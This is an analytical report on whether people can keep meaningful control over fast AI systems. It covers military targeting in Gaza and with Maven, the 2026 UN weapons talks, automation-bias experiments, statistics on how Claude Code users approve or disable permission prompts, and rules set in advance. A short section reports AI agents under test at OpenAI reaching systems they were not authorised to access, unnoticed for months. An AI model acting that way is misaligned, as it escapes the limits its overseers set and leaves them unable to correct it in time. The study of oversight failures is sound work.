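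Amoroso and colleagues distinguish two reasons for a shortage of time. Sometimes the situation itself leaves little. A nuclear missile typically takes less than thirty minutes from launch to impact, and in that time a government has to detect it, confirm the attack and decide what to do. Supporters of AI in early-warning systems hope that faster detection would give leaders more time to decide. Amoroso and colleagues reply that leaders would have to use some of that time to check the system. Even one with an excellent record can be wrong when it matters most, it may make mistakes no human would, and it may be unable to explain its reasons in a form that people can follow quickly.

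AI gives leaders more time to decide only if it saves more time than the extra time needed to check its warning, compared with an ordinary one. If a system saves two minutes but its warning takes four extra minutes to check, leaders have two minutes less. Amoroso and colleagues estimate neither quantity, so they have good reason to doubt that AI gives leaders more time, but they haven't proved that it doesn't. An independent radar that could confirm or contradict the warning within seconds might make the extra checking time very small.

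In September 1983, Soviet satellites mistook sunlight on clouds for launches and reported that the United States had fired five missiles. Stanislav Petrov, the duty officer, judged it a false alarm, partly because a real first strike would have involved far more than five. The warning system could not take that reason for doubt into account, and Petrov needed a few minutes to act on it.

The other shortage of time is *induced*. Commanders set a pace too fast for checking, even though nothing in the situation requires haste. Amoroso and colleagues take their example from Gaza.

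### Targeting in Gaza, Iraq and Iran

After Hamas's attack of 7 October 2023, the Israeli military used several data systems to help it bomb Gaza. Most of what the public knows about them comes from two investigations by the Israeli journalist Yuval Abraham, published by +972 Magazine and Local Call in November 2023 and April 2024. Both relied heavily on anonymous intelligence officers. Abraham reported that one system, the Gospel, recommended buildings to attack, and that another, Lavender, at one point marked as many as 37,000 people as suspected militants.

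One officer said that people often served only as a "rubber stamp" and that he normally spent about twenty seconds on a target before authorising a bombing, mainly to confirm the person was male. Another compared the work to a factory and said that superiors judged staff by how many targets they produced. The officers also said they knew from a check of several hundred names that about one in ten of the people Lavender marked had a loose connection with militants or none.

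The Israeli military disputed the main points in 2024, saying that it did not use an AI system that identifies terrorists or predicts whether someone is one, and that Lavender was a database for cross-referencing intelligence. It also said its directives required analysts to examine each target independently and check that it was lawful. These statements do not fully address the officers' accounts of what people did in practice. But outsiders have no logs of how long each review took, and a few anonymous accounts cannot establish how typical twenty seconds was.

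The figure for how much automation sped up target production is better supported. Amoroso and colleagues attribute to undisclosed sources the statement that automation raised output from 50 targets a year to 100 a day. Aviv Kochavi, the military's former chief of staff, said the same on the record in 2023, about fighting in May 2021. So the serious dispute is over what the reviewers did with the targets, not whether they were produced faster.

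If the officers' account is right, the shortage of time was largely a choice. Reviewing 37,000 names takes about 206 hours at twenty seconds each, and 18,500 hours at half an hour each. Fifty reviewers working ten hours a day could finish the longer review in 37 days. The military could have found those reviewers, or attacked fewer people in the first weeks. A man the military expects to find at home at night will often be there the next night too, although some targets move before anyone can check them properly.

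Amoroso and colleagues conclude that the reported practice broke the duty to take precautions in attack, which requires commanders to do everything feasible to verify a target. This conclusion depends on the reporting being accurate. If it is, commanders can hardly argue that longer checks were not feasible, because they set the pace themselves.

The incentives may have mattered as much as the pace. Operators who wrongly override the machine get the blame, but if they approve a bad recommendation they can point to the machine, so they have a reason to agree even with unlimited time. The section *Can people who must approve machine decisions keep up?* covers the experiments on how readily people accept a machine's advice.

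American forces have had similar ambitions. Maven, a Pentagon programme that began in 2017, uses machine learning to find objects of interest in drone footage and other data. An official at US Central Command told Bloomberg that its algorithms had helped to narrow down targets for more than 85 air strikes in Iraq and Syria on 2 February 2024, with a person checking every step. That year Emelia Probasco of Georgetown University reported that an army corps using Maven wanted to make 1,000 decisions an hour about which targets to strike or dismiss. She found that about 20 people could match a targeting staff that had numbered some 2,000 in the Iraq war. If 20 people made 1,000 decisions an hour, each person would have an average of 72 seconds per decision.

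The most recent case is the war with Iran. In an April 2026 paper, Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI), a US advocacy group, cites press reports that American forces used Anthropic's Claude inside Maven and struck targets at a rate that people alone could not have sustained. The paper also reports targeting errors, and says that senators wrote to the Pentagon in March with questions about the bombing of a school and other civilian casualties. ARI does not tie any specific error to an AI recommendation, and considers it unclear whether analysts could really assess the recommendations they received.

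Checking is hardest when a system is working in unfamiliar surroundings. Maven's image recognition was trained mainly on footage of Afghanistan. According to ARI, it was little help in tracking refugees when Russia invaded Ukraine in 2022, until the Pentagon added satellite images from Ukraine to its training data. Such a system can give wrong results with high confidence, so operators need time to look for evidence from outside the system.

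### What five seconds can secure

ARI proposes that Congress require a decision window of at least five seconds before an autonomous weapon kills. Commanders could waive the rule when a mission required it, as long as they notified Congress, and the rule would not cover defensive systems that must act without delay. ARI also wants manufacturers to show, before they get a contract, where their systems work, how they fail and what they should not be used for.

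ARI bases its five-second minimum on research into how quickly people grasp a situation. As ARI reads it, people need at least about three seconds to form even a minimal picture, keep improving until about seven, and then benefit less and less from more time. Five seconds is therefore near the bottom of the useful range, as ARI acknowledges. But the same paper also argues that when the whole engagement lasts ten seconds or less, the difference between automatic and manual operation becomes meaningless because an operator cannot take in a recommendation and override it, which implies that ARI's own minimum is too short.

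One of the studies that ARI cites also supports a standard longer than five seconds. Lu, Coster and de Winter (2017) showed 34 people video clips of traffic on a three-lane road and then asked them to reconstruct the scene. People's placement of the cars stopped improving much after 7 to 12 seconds of video, but their estimates of the cars' speeds relative to their own were still improving at 20 seconds. Working out who is in a building on a battlefield is harder than remembering where cars were on a motorway.

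Five seconds could let an operator stop an obvious mistake, such as a strike on a vehicle with a visible red cross. It would not be enough to confirm the target's identity or find out who else is at home. By the Israeli officer's account, 20 seconds was enough to check that the target was male. ARI's rule might not have covered that case, because it applies to autonomous attacks and a person had approved this one.

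The time available for each decision also depends on how many requests arrive at once. If one operator supervises 40 drones that all find targets in the same five seconds, the operator has an eighth of a second for each target. A useful law would have to guarantee each operator a minimum time per decision, which would limit how many weapons one person may supervise.

ARI's better argument for the five-second minimum is that it makes human approval the normal case. A commander who wants to remove the person must use an exception or a waiver, and Congress can count the waivers. That would be worth having even if the five seconds achieved very little, as long as nobody treats meeting the legal minimum as proof of a proper review.

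### When nobody can wait for a person

The strongest opposition to any minimum decision time comes from people who defend ships and bases. An anti-ship missile flying just below the speed of sound covers about 300 metres a second, so it comes 1.5 kilometres closer during five seconds of thought. That is roughly the effective range of Phalanx, the US Navy's last-resort defensive gun, and a ship that waits for approval when a missile is that close will be hit.

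Keeping a person in charge can also be fatal, so human approval is not always the safer choice. In May 1987 an Iraqi jet fired two missiles at the frigate USS Stark in the Persian Gulf. The ship's Phalanx anti-missile gun was on standby and did not fire, and 37 sailors died.

Jamming creates a similar problem. Ukrainian and Russian forces block each other's radio signals, so a pilot often loses contact with a drone just before it reaches its target. On some drones, software can now follow the pilot's chosen target for the last stretch of the flight. Kateryna Bondar of the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, reported in 2025 that this kind of autonomy raised the share of successful attacks from 10–20% to around 70–80%. But a pilot who has lost contact cannot call off the attack if a child walks into view. ARI calls lost communications the strongest operational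 case for autonomy, but points out that nobody can correct a mistake once contact is lost.

Air defence incidents show, however, that the speed of an attack is only part of the problem. In March 2003, during the Iraq war, a US Patriot battery shot down a British Tornado jet and killed its two crew. The operators had less than ten seconds to decide. The army then kept Patriot launchers on standby, so that nothing would fire unless a person took a deliberate step. Days later an officer ordered launchers from standby to ready, intending only to prepare them. The change set off an automatic attack that killed an American pilot. According to the account that ARI quotes, the officer either did not know this would happen or forgot in the heat of the moment.

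So the army had added a human step, but the officer carried it out without deciding anything. More time would have helped only if the officer had known what the order did. Tracing requires someone who understands the system, and it failed here because of training and design long before the battle.

People can also make mistakes when they have some time and the machine is right. In July 1988 the cruiser USS Vincennes shot down an Iranian airliner, killing 290 people. The crew had several minutes to decide, and the ship's computer correctly showed the aircraft climbing, but some crew members reported that it was descending towards the ship.

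An exemption for defence seems justified where a person cannot act in time, the targets are objects such as missiles, and civilians can avoid the area. The sleeping captain's order meets all three conditions. The exemption becomes dangerous when armies stretch it, since they can describe almost any attack as defensive. People can decide in advance what qualifies, when they have months to think.

### Is "meaningful" too vague?

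Rebecca Crootof, a law professor, argued in *A Meaningful Floor for "Meaningful Human Control"* (2016) that the phrase had wide support among governments because it was imprecise. A rule based on it would settle very little, since one government may read it as a ban on all autonomous weapons and another as a description of what its armed forces already do.

Merel Ekelhof, who has studied how militaries choose targets, points out in *Moving Beyond Semantics on Autonomous Weapons* (2019) that intelligence officers, lawyers, planners and a commander may work on a planned air strike for days before the pilot takes off. The pilot may see the target only as a set of coordinates, so meaningful control does not lie in the cockpit. On this view, it is more useful to ask what each person contributed and when, and the word "meaningful" does little to help answer that.

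Vagueness alone is not a decisive objection. The law of war forbids attacks that would cause "excessive" harm to civilians and requires "feasible" precautions, and nobody proposes to abolish those rules because they lack numbers. Numerical rules have their own weakness, since an army can comply with the five-second rule, for example, and still learn nothing about the target.

Vague legal terms usually become more exact as courts apply them in public. Drivers know roughly what "careless" means because judges have decided thousands of cases. Armed forces keep most targeting records and weapons reviews secret, so "meaningful" has had little chance to become more exact in the same way. Regularly publishing how long reviews took and how often reviewers said no would do more to define the term than rewording it. For example, if reviewers rejected nothing in 5,000 cases, they probably weren't really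 assessing them.

### What governments agreed in November 2026

Governments have discussed these questions for more than ten years under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a treaty with 128 member states that limits weapons such as mines and blinding lasers. Its members decide by consensus, so any one of them can block a decision.

A group of government experts spent three years drafting possible elements of an agreement. It adopted its final report by consensus on 4 September 2026, according to a UN transcript. IANS's *US, Russia weaken UN killer-AI safeguards* (2026) relays a Washington Post report that the United States and Russia had forced out several safeguards, including a requirement for people to review targets that AI had selected. The Post relied on documents and three people familiar with the talks, according to NV's *U.S. and Russia remove ethical safeguards from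 draft U.N. agreement* (2026). Human Rights Watch's *UN Talks on Killer Robots ends with Calls for Negotiations Growing* (2026) says the group's report understates the progress made but is a sufficient basis for negotiations.

Governments disagree even about the meaning of the words that stayed in the report. In another UN transcript, Turkey said that "control" and "human judgment" in the report create no new legal standard and do not require constant direct control of a weapon. That is roughly the American reading, and nearly the opposite of what Article 36 wanted.

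At the end of October, 163 countries voted for a UN resolution on the subject, as Løvold (2026), in *AI weapons treaty talks to conclude by 2028, CCW committee chair proposes*, reports. The convention's members then met in Geneva from 16 November for their review conference, held every five years or so. Around 100 countries wanted binding rules, while the United States, Russia and Israel opposed them, according to Reuters' *States Agree to UN Talks Aiming to Regulate 'Killer Robots' by 2028* (2026). The most detailed account of what followed comes from a supporter of a treaty, Løvold (2026), in *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons*, who describes how the proposed task shrank:

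| Date | Wording under discussion |
|---|---|
| 23 October | Negotiate a treaty, with a "draft protocol" by 2028 |
| Thursday 19 November, evening | "Consider and formulate" as an alternative to "negotiate"; "instrument or instruments" as an alternative to "protocol" |
| Friday afternoon | Negotiate a "framework protocol" that would mainly specify and codify existing law |
| Saturday, about 2:00 a.m. | "Negotiate, by consensus, an instrument, including prohibitions and restrictions" |
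| Saturday, by 3:30 a.m. | "Elaborate, by consensus, an instrument" |

The members agreed that the experts will work on this instrument in 2027 and 2028. According to JURIST's *UN arms conference falls short of treaty mandate on autonomous weapons* (2026), they left open whether it will be legally binding and will return to that question when the drafting is finished. They also did not settle whether it will prohibit anything or how much human control it will require. The Swiss chair called the result a significant achievement, but the ICRC regretted the lack of a clear mandate to negotiate binding rules.

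The rules may not cover decision-support systems even if the talks succeed. The *Rolling text* (GGE on LAWS, 2025), a draft by the expert group, describes a lethal autonomous weapon as one that can "identify, select, and engage a target" without human intervention. A system that recommends 100 targets a day to a person who approves each in twenty seconds does not fit that description. The proposal to have people review AI-selected targets might have filled part of this gap, but the experts' report no longer contains it.

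The conference was also an example of the pacing problem. Because any of its 128 members can block a decision, the talks can hardly change anything a major military power already does. Meanwhile, armies are buying and using the weapons. ARI warns that programmes gain supporters once contracts exist and that forces come to depend on the weapons they have, so these programmes will probably be harder to reverse in 2028 than they are now.

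Governments that want a treaty could negotiate one elsewhere, as they did for anti-personnel mines in 1997 and cluster munitions in 2008. The United States, Russia and China never joined either treaty, and several European states have recently moved to leave the one on mines. A treaty made this way would let its members decide for themselves, but it might not bind the most advanced armies.

### From one attack to the direction of a society

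Most definitions of meaningful human control are about the decision to carry out a single attack, which is unusually well defined. A commander has a recognised right to make it, the aim is usually clear, and law already limits the options. A society deciding how much of its economy or government to hand to AI has no such commander. Its members disagree about the aim, and they deliberate partly to find out what they want.

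This makes tracking hard to transfer. The ship's guns could respond to the captain's reasons because the captain had reasons. A ministry might use an AI system that surveys citizens every week and adjusts housing policy to match what most of them want. The minister understands the system and will resign if it does harm. Tracking and tracing both seem to hold. But the citizens have never argued with one another, so those who would have changed their minds after hearing the other side have had no chance to. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven set out to explain when people are responsible for what a machine does, and a person can be responsible for a decision they had no right to make. Whether citizens could give such a system valid instructions beforehand is discussed in *Can the public decide in time, through rules set in advance or AI representatives?*.

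People can also control each decision without controlling the total. Suppose an army reviews 1,000 targets a day, each carefully and lawfully. Whoever bought software that could find that many targets has still chosen, perhaps without meaning to, to fight a war at that pace. No reviewer can refuse that choice, because each sees one target at a time. Similarly, a country's officials could properly approve every use of AI in its courts, schools and hospitals without anyone ever asking the public whether it wants all of them together.

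## Can people who must approve machine decisions keep up?

Someone who approves a machine's decisions one at a time can lose control just by running out of time. How soon that happens depends on how many decisions the machine makes per hour and how long a proper review takes.

Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) provides a realistic figure for the machine. Claude Code typically works for about 45 seconds before it finishes, asks a question or the user interrupts it. An agent that did this without a break would complete 80 such turns an hour. Suppose a careful developer needs three minutes to check a turn. The developer can then check 20 an hour, or a quarter of the agent's work. In general, if machines take *n* actions an hour and each review takes *m* minutes, one person can examine a share of

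60 / (*n* × *m*).

Developers can also run several agents at once, which shrinks the share quickly:

| Agents | Turns an hour | Share one person can check at three minutes each | Time per turn if the person approves everything |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 80 | 25% | 45 seconds |
| 5 | 400 | 5% | 9 seconds |
| 20 | 1,600 | 1.25% | About 2 seconds |

If agents have to wait for approval, people check every turn, but the agents spend most of their time waiting. With a three-minute review after every 45-second turn, an agent completes 16 turns an hour instead of 80, a slowdown that few employers who bought it for speed would accept.

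The reviewer has reasons to hurry too. If one turn in 500 is dangerous, checking every turn for three minutes takes a developer 25 hours per dangerous turn. After a few hundred harmless requests, approving without checking seems like a sensible use of time, and on most days it is, so approval can become a formality even when reviewers aren't lazy.

### What users do with approval requests

Claude Code's users approve 97% of its requests for permission to act, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). That rate alone is weak evidence that many had stopped checking the requests, because most are probably harmless and a careful user would approve nearly all of them. Users' settings are better evidence. About 62% had at some point turned the requests off or clicked "don't ask again" for shell commands, which can do almost anything on a computer. A quarter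 of interactive sessions started with the requests turned off.

Anthropic also tested whether people notice a dangerous request. A research vendor gave 1,053 paid testers coding work and, partway through each session, replaced one permission request with one for a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers, or 13.6%, refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more requests.

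Anthropic published these figures to justify replacing the requests with an automated check, so it had a reason to make human review look bad. The testers also had nothing of their own at risk, and a developer working with a real customer database would probably check more carefully. But low stakes do not easily explain why people got worse during a session, since the stakes were just as low at the start.

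In earlier data, mostly from late 2025, new users let the agent run without any approval in about 20% of sessions, while users with 750 sessions of experience did so in more than 40%. The experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for new users. Anthropic interprets this as a shift from approving each step to watching and intervening.

That may be so, but users most often interrupted to supply missing technical information or corrections (32%) or because the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much (17%). Preventing harm was not among the five reasons the company lists. Users were evidently checking whether the work was going well, which is different from watching for danger.

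Sometimes people intervene less because there is less to correct. Between August and December 2025, Anthropic's staff went from intervening 5.4 times per session to 3.3, while the agent's success rate on their hardest tasks doubled.

### Why people accept a machine's mistakes

Automation bias also affects experts. The review *Augmentation or erosion?* describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms with suggestions they believed came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to build trust, and 12 of the other 40 were wrong. When the suggestion was wrong, accuracy fell from about 80% to 20% among the least experienced radiologists and from 82% to 46% among the very experienced. A hospital would probably soon stop using a product that was wrong this often, so the experiment is better evidence of how far trust can mislead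 people than of how often it does.

*Stuck on Suggestions* (Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues, 2026) found a smaller effect. In the study, 28 pathology experts estimated the percentage of tumour cells in 20 images, first alone and then, two weeks later, with advice from an AI system. The advice improved the estimates overall, but about 7% of the time the experts gave up a correct answer for the system's wrong one. A time limit on half of the images did not make these switches more frequent, but it made the resulting errors larger.

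In the other direct test of time pressure, *Time Pressure Increases Automation Reliance in a Face Matching Task* (2025), Hua, Hancock and Carragher showed 129 people pairs of face photographs for two, five or ten seconds and asked whether both showed the same person. After answering, participants saw a simulated recognition system's answer and could change their own. They relied on the system more when they had seen the faces for less time. When the system was wrong, their accuracy fell by 44% after two seconds of viewing and by 31% after ten. The difference between these drops was not statistically significant, but the system made only two errors at each viewing time, so the experiment could easily have missed a real effect.

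The experiments only weakly support the idea that people accept a machine's errors because they are rushed. People accept many of these errors even when they have time. Giving weapons operators longer to decide, for example, may achieve little unless they also have independent evidence to check.

Hua and colleagues also found that human review made the results worse. The system alone was right 92.3% of the time, but people using it were right only 78.9% of the time because they missed most of its errors and overruled some of its correct answers. The participants were members of the public, and trained examiners might have done better.

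It is less certain how much automation bias matters in ordinary work. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) counts nine studies that found it and four that did not. The four that did not all tested experts on tasks suited to their work, while five of the nine used paid online workers who had no stake in the answer and an incentive to finish quickly. The same criticism applies to Anthropic's testers. Effort also matters. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes an experiment in which 2,784 people were less likely to correct a suggestion labelled as AI's when correcting it took extra work. Refusing a machine's decision also takes extra work, because the person has to figure out what to do instead, while approving it usually takes one click.

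### Twice the output, with no more reversals

At one software firm, the share of code changes that developers later reversed did not rise as output more than doubled, though one would expect more failures if human review is this weak. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) followed 802 developers at the firm, whose chief technology officer set a goal in June 2025 of doubling output with AI within a year. The firm counted *pull requests*, which are proposed changes to shared code that a colleague usually checks before they go in. The average active developer went from 21 a month in early 2025 to 44 in April 2026.

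This is good evidence against the claim that software falls apart when people stop checking it, but it does not show that people kept up. The number of changes tripled while the number of reviewers grew by only half. The share of changes reviewed by at least one person fell from 89% to 68%, and the share with a written human comment fell from about 39% to 21%. The share covered by automated reviewers rose from 19% to 84%.

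Before the goal, people commented on about 39 of every 100 changes. By April 2026, there were about 310 changes for every 100 before, and people commented on about 65 of them. So people reviewed more than before, but the number of changes without a human comment rose from about 61 to about 245.

Several things could explain why reversals did not become more common. The AI-written code may have been good enough, or the automated reviewers may have caught what people used to catch. Human review may never have caught many of the faults that lead to reversals. Faults may also have gone unnoticed, since somebody has to find a fault before reversing the change, and people were now reading a smaller share of the code. He and colleagues see their results as evidence against a sudden drop in quality, but they cannot rule out slower problems, such as code that becomes harder to maintain.

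When people at the firm reviewed AI-written changes, they seem to have taken them seriously. These changes drew about 9% more human comments than comparable ones and took about 20% longer to go from first human review to approval. *Who Pays the Review Cost?* (2026) cites similarly mixed findings from elsewhere. In one study, many AI-generated changes got no review. In another, which covered 278,790 review conversations, reviewers went through 11.8% more rounds on AI-generated code than on human-written code.

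Attention to human-written code has fallen too. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) examines public projects for AI research and development. By June 2026, reviewers' comments per line had fallen to 36% of the early 2024 rate on AI-assisted changes, and to 46% on changes with no trace of AI. Reviewers have to divide their attention between the two, so a large volume of machine-written code can also reduce the scrutiny that colleagues' work gets. Using AI for some of the reviewing may not help much. *Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices* (2026), a survey of developers, found no support for the idea that AI review removes the difficulty of keeping up.

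### Laws that rely on a human check

Many governments have nevertheless made human oversight their main safeguard. Green (2021), in *The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms*, reviewed 41 laws, bills and official documents that call for it. Twenty restrict decisions made "solely" by automated means, which an agency can get round by having someone click a button to approve each decision. Fourteen emphasise that officials are free to overrule the algorithm. Seven require "meaningful" human involvement but do not define it precisely.

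Green argues that people cannot reliably do what any of these policies expects of them. London police judged a live facial recognition system's matches to be correct three times as often as they were. American judges do overrule risk scores, but often to detain people the algorithm would have released, and they tend to be harsher on Black defendants than on white defendants with the same score. Several policies recommend explaining the algorithm's reasoning to the overseer, but explanations can make people trust its wrong answers more.

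The second flaw is political, because a promise of human oversight makes a bad system easier to adopt and then gives leaders someone junior to blame. Detroit police arrested a man because of a false facial recognition match, and their chief blamed a sloppy investigation. But police leaders had chosen the system, and the chief had acknowledged that it was wrong 96% of the time.

Green would require agencies to justify an algorithm in writing, show evidence that the proposed human oversight works, and get public approval before using it. The decision to use the algorithm would then be made by people who have time to deliberate. This process suits a risk score that stays the same for ten years better than an AI model that its developer replaces every few months. With the AI model, the agency would have to repeat the process for each new version or rely on evidence about a version it no longer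 uses.

Some evidence does favor human overseers. Child-welfare staff in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, overruled many of their algorithm's errors. Green also sees promise in asking people for their own judgment before they see the machine's, although Hua's participants did this and often still gave up correct answers. It seems right to require an agency that relies on a human check to show that the check catches errors.

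### What Article 14 of the EU AI Act requires

When Green reviewed these policies, the AI Act was still a proposal. Article 14 of the final law covers "high-risk" systems, including those that assess people's eligibility for public benefits. Developers must design these systems so that people can oversee them effectively while they are in use. As far as is appropriate and proportionate, the overseers must be able to:

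- understand what the system can and cannot do, and notice when it behaves abnormally;
- remain aware of automation bias, which the article mentions by name;
- interpret the output correctly;
- decide not to use the system, or disregard, override or reverse its output;
- stop the system safely.

Another article requires organisations that use high-risk systems to choose overseers with the necessary competence, training and authority. If a system identifies people at a distance by their faces or other physical features, two people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it, with some exceptions for policing and border control. Article 14 was due to apply from August 2026, but the Commission proposed postponing it, in some cases until August 2028.

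The article is more realistic than most of the policies Green reviewed, but it sets no minimum time for a review and no share of errors that overseers must catch. Knowing about automation bias also gives people little protection against it. Hua and colleagues told their participants exactly how accurate the system was, and they still followed its mistakes. Adding a second reviewer helps only modestly. If each person independently caught 13.6% of dangerous cases, as Anthropic's testers did, two people would catch about 25%, and fewer if the same things misled both.

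Article 14 also does not cover some of the fastest AI systems, because the Act exempts purely military systems and does not list general programming agents as a high-risk use.

### From May to July at OpenAI

Article 14 expects people to notice when a system is behaving abnormally, but they may not understand what is wrong. In 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing gained access to systems they were not supposed to reach. According to *Who Can Say No?* (Rosenbacke, Rosenbacke and colleagues, 2026), which draws on a report by a UN scientific panel, engineers saw some unauthorised traffic in May but did not understand its wider significance until an audit in July.

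The delay was between one and three months, at a company with more expertise in these systems than almost any other. A few extra seconds to approve each action would probably not have shortened it, because somebody had to connect the traffic with other events to understand it. Rosenbacke and colleagues define control as the capacity to detect a serious problem and intervene while that can still change the outcome. The July audit met only part of this standard, since it came too late to prevent what had already happened.

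### Reviewing samples, exceptions and policies

Instead of trying to approve every action, people could check a sample, look closely at the exceptions and spend the rest of their time on the policies that govern the system. Anthropic similarly argues that effective oversight means being able to intervene when it matters. Article 14 is also compatible with this approach, because it requires oversight in proportion to a system's risks and autonomy.

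Sampling works well for common faults. Sixteen agents working an eight-hour day complete about 10,000 turns, and one person who spends three minutes on each review can check 160 turns in that time, or 1.6%. If 1% of the turns contain a fault, the reviewer has about an 80% chance of finding at least one that day. If only one turn is disastrous, the reviewer has a 1.6% chance of finding it, usually after the damage is done. A reviewer who samples finished work can estimate how often the system goes wrong but cannot stop most individual mistakes.

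Reviewing only the exceptions keeps some of that chance. In a sample of almost a million actions by AI agents, Anthropic estimated that 0.8% were irreversible. At that rate, 10,000 actions would include about 80 irreversible ones, which one person could check in four hours at three minutes each. But another program has to pick out those 80, and the reviewer never sees the ones it misses. Anthropic's estimate also relied on Claude to classify the actions. A series of steps can also do harm when no single step looks exceptional, as the months of delay at OpenAI suggest.

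The best evidence for having people review policies is that Claude Code's users reject 39% of the plans it presents for approval, but only 3% of its requests for permission to run single commands. Some of the rejected plans must have been rejected for taste or cost rather than safety, but the rejections show that people read the plans. Users see a plan once, before the work starts, in terms they understand. But circumstances can change after the approval, as they did for the sleeping captain when the ceasefire began.

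People who stop reviewing individual cases may also become worse at judging the ones that still reach them. Green cites an old finding that operators lose skill at work machines do for them. A developer who has read only 1.6% of the code for two years may not know it well enough to tell whether an exception is dangerous.

Approving policies in advance, rather than individual decisions, works least well when a decision is about a particular person. An official may approve a sound housing benefit policy in March, and in October the system may refuse a woman whose situation nobody had thought of, without any official having considered her case. The law can give her a right to request human review, but as Green points out, many people lack the knowledge or means to use such a right, and those who do use it must wait for an answer while the refusal stands.

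## Can the public decide in time, through rules set in advance or AI representatives?

Setting rules in advance is one of the few ways to leave a decision with the people entitled to make it without slowing the machine. But a legislature writing rules for fast machines cannot foresee every case, just as an official approving a benefit policy cannot. Another way is to speed up deliberation, using AI systems that draft compromises or represent citizens who have no time to take part.

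### Orders signed in advance

In the 1970s patients began to leave advance care directives to refuse treatments such as tube feeding or resuscitation if they later could not speak for themselves. *Meaningful Human Command* (Devitt, 2023) proposes a military version, the *advance control directive*. A commander signs it before an autonomous system sets off to fix what the system may do while nobody can intervene.

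Most of the work comes before the directive is signed. The commander and a team of lawyers, engineers and decision scientists run the system in simulation at a speed people can follow, slowing down a cyber defence program that acts in milliseconds or speeding up an underwater drone that spends weeks crossing an empty ocean. The directive describes the machine, the conditions it may work in, the missions covered, and the commander's goals and tolerance for risk. It makes the manufacturer responsible for the functions it designed and the commander responsible for the behaviour he or she authorised. The machine must keep records for later review.

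A signature alone is weak evidence of consent. A patient who agreed based on misleading information has not really consented, and Devitt applies the same test to a commander who saw only the facts that suited someone else's agenda.

Devitt also cites extensive evidence that care directives in medicine fail to improve the outcomes that matter, because illnesses change quickly and it is very hard to discuss enough of the possibilities beforehand. Devitt responds that people can limit an autonomous system to a few functions, and that it will not depart from the agreement. This makes the system more predictable, but not the world around it. The sleeping captain's guns were a problem precisely because they still followed their earlier instructions at midnight.

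Navies already rely on preset rules for missile defence. In *Army of None* (2018), Paul Scharre describes how American ships with the Aegis defence system use "doctrine", a set of conditions on things like a target's speed, height and heading. In the most automatic mode, the system fires at whatever meets the conditions unless someone stops it.

Rules written calmly in advance can still be wrong for the battle. In 2003, a Patriot battery shot down a British Tornado after mistaking it for a missile that homes in on radar. British investigators found that the computer's criteria for recognising such missiles were based on types from all over the world and were much too broad for a war against Iraq. Somebody could have narrowed the criteria before the war began.

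### What the rules leave open

In 1958 the legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart gave what became the standard example of an incomplete rule. A ban on vehicles in a park clearly covers cars, but it is unclear whether it covers roller skates or a toy car. Somebody has to decide, usually not the person who wrote the rule. Contracts also leave gaps, and the economists Sanford Grossman and Oliver Hart argued in 1986 that when a contract does not cover a situation, whoever owns the asset decides, and that ownership consists of this leftover power.

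With autonomous systems, the power to decide cases the rules don't cover may go to people who do not know they have it. Devitt imagines an autonomous naval vessel that encounters a stranded boat carrying Australian citizens. It could help them, but that might reveal its position. If its directive does not cover the case, the outcome depends on a default built by engineers who never considered the choice.

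Rules in ordinary language leave even more open to interpretation. *Full-Stack Alignment* gives the example of a student who asks an AI system for the answers to a take-home exam, when the system has been instructed to be helpful to users. It could arguably help by supplying the answers, by refusing so that the student learns, or by explaining the ideas without giving the answers. The system has to interpret the instruction in each new situation, with no guarantee of consistency. Changing the instruction can also have side effects. For example, adding "but be safe" might make the system refuse all medical advice. Such rules therefore leave much of the discretion to the model and, through its training, to the company that developed it.

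Legislatures lose choices in the same way. In September 2001 the US Congress authorised the president to use force against those responsible for that month's attacks and anyone who had harboured them. The authorisation had no end date, and by 2014 the government was relying on it to bomb the Islamic State, a group that was by then fighting al-Qaeda. Government lawyers, rather than Congress, had decided that it covered this group.

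Speed makes these gaps matter more. Suppose a rule's drafters foresaw 99.9% of cases. An office that makes 50 decisions a day will meet an unforeseen case about every 20 days, and its staff will have time to discuss it. A system that makes 10,000 decisions a day will meet ten a day. With the same rule, the faster system leaves far more decisions to whoever interprets it.

One remedy is to make the machine stop and ask whenever a case is new, but that works only if the machine can recognise a new case. Devitt describes a sensor that identifies an enemy truck with 95% confidence when the object is really a set of cardboard wheels put there to fool it. With confidence that high, the system would have no reason to stop and ask. Stopping also has to be safe, which it mostly is in a stock market but often is not in a battle.

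### Expiry dates and named owners

Nobody can write a complete rule, but people can limit how long an incomplete one lasts. An expiry date forces the entitled body to look at the rule again, and the best term depends on how fast circumstances change. Let each renewal cost *R*. Suppose something important changes *h* times a month on average, and an outdated rule then does damage *D* a month until someone replaces it. If the rule comes up for renewal every *E* months, a change falls on average halfway through the term, so the rule stays outdated for about *E*/2 months. The monthly cost is then roughly

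*R*/*E* + *hDE*/2,

which is lowest when

*E* = √(2*R* / *hD*).

If renewing a rule costs £40,000, an outdated rule causes £20,000 of damage a month, and something important changes every three years, the best term is 12 months. If something important changes every nine months, the best term is about six months. This is encouraging for legislatures, because circumstances that change four times as fast require renewals only twice as often.

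The formula assumes that people think when they renew an authorisation. The Patriot Act, passed by the US Congress in October 2001, set sixteen surveillance powers to expire on 31 December 2005. After some short extensions, Congress made fourteen of them permanent in March 2006. A scheduled renewal can become as automatic as approving an AI agent's hundredth request. It would help to let an authorisation lapse unless its supporters publish what the system did under it, including in unforeseen cases. The rule also needs a safe fallback for when an authorisation lapses, because a ship whose missile defence switches off on a known date would be easy to attack.

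A named owner can deal with changes that arise between renewals, because that person has the duty to notice them and the power to act. Devitt wants one commander to sign and answer for each directive, even when many people contributed to it.

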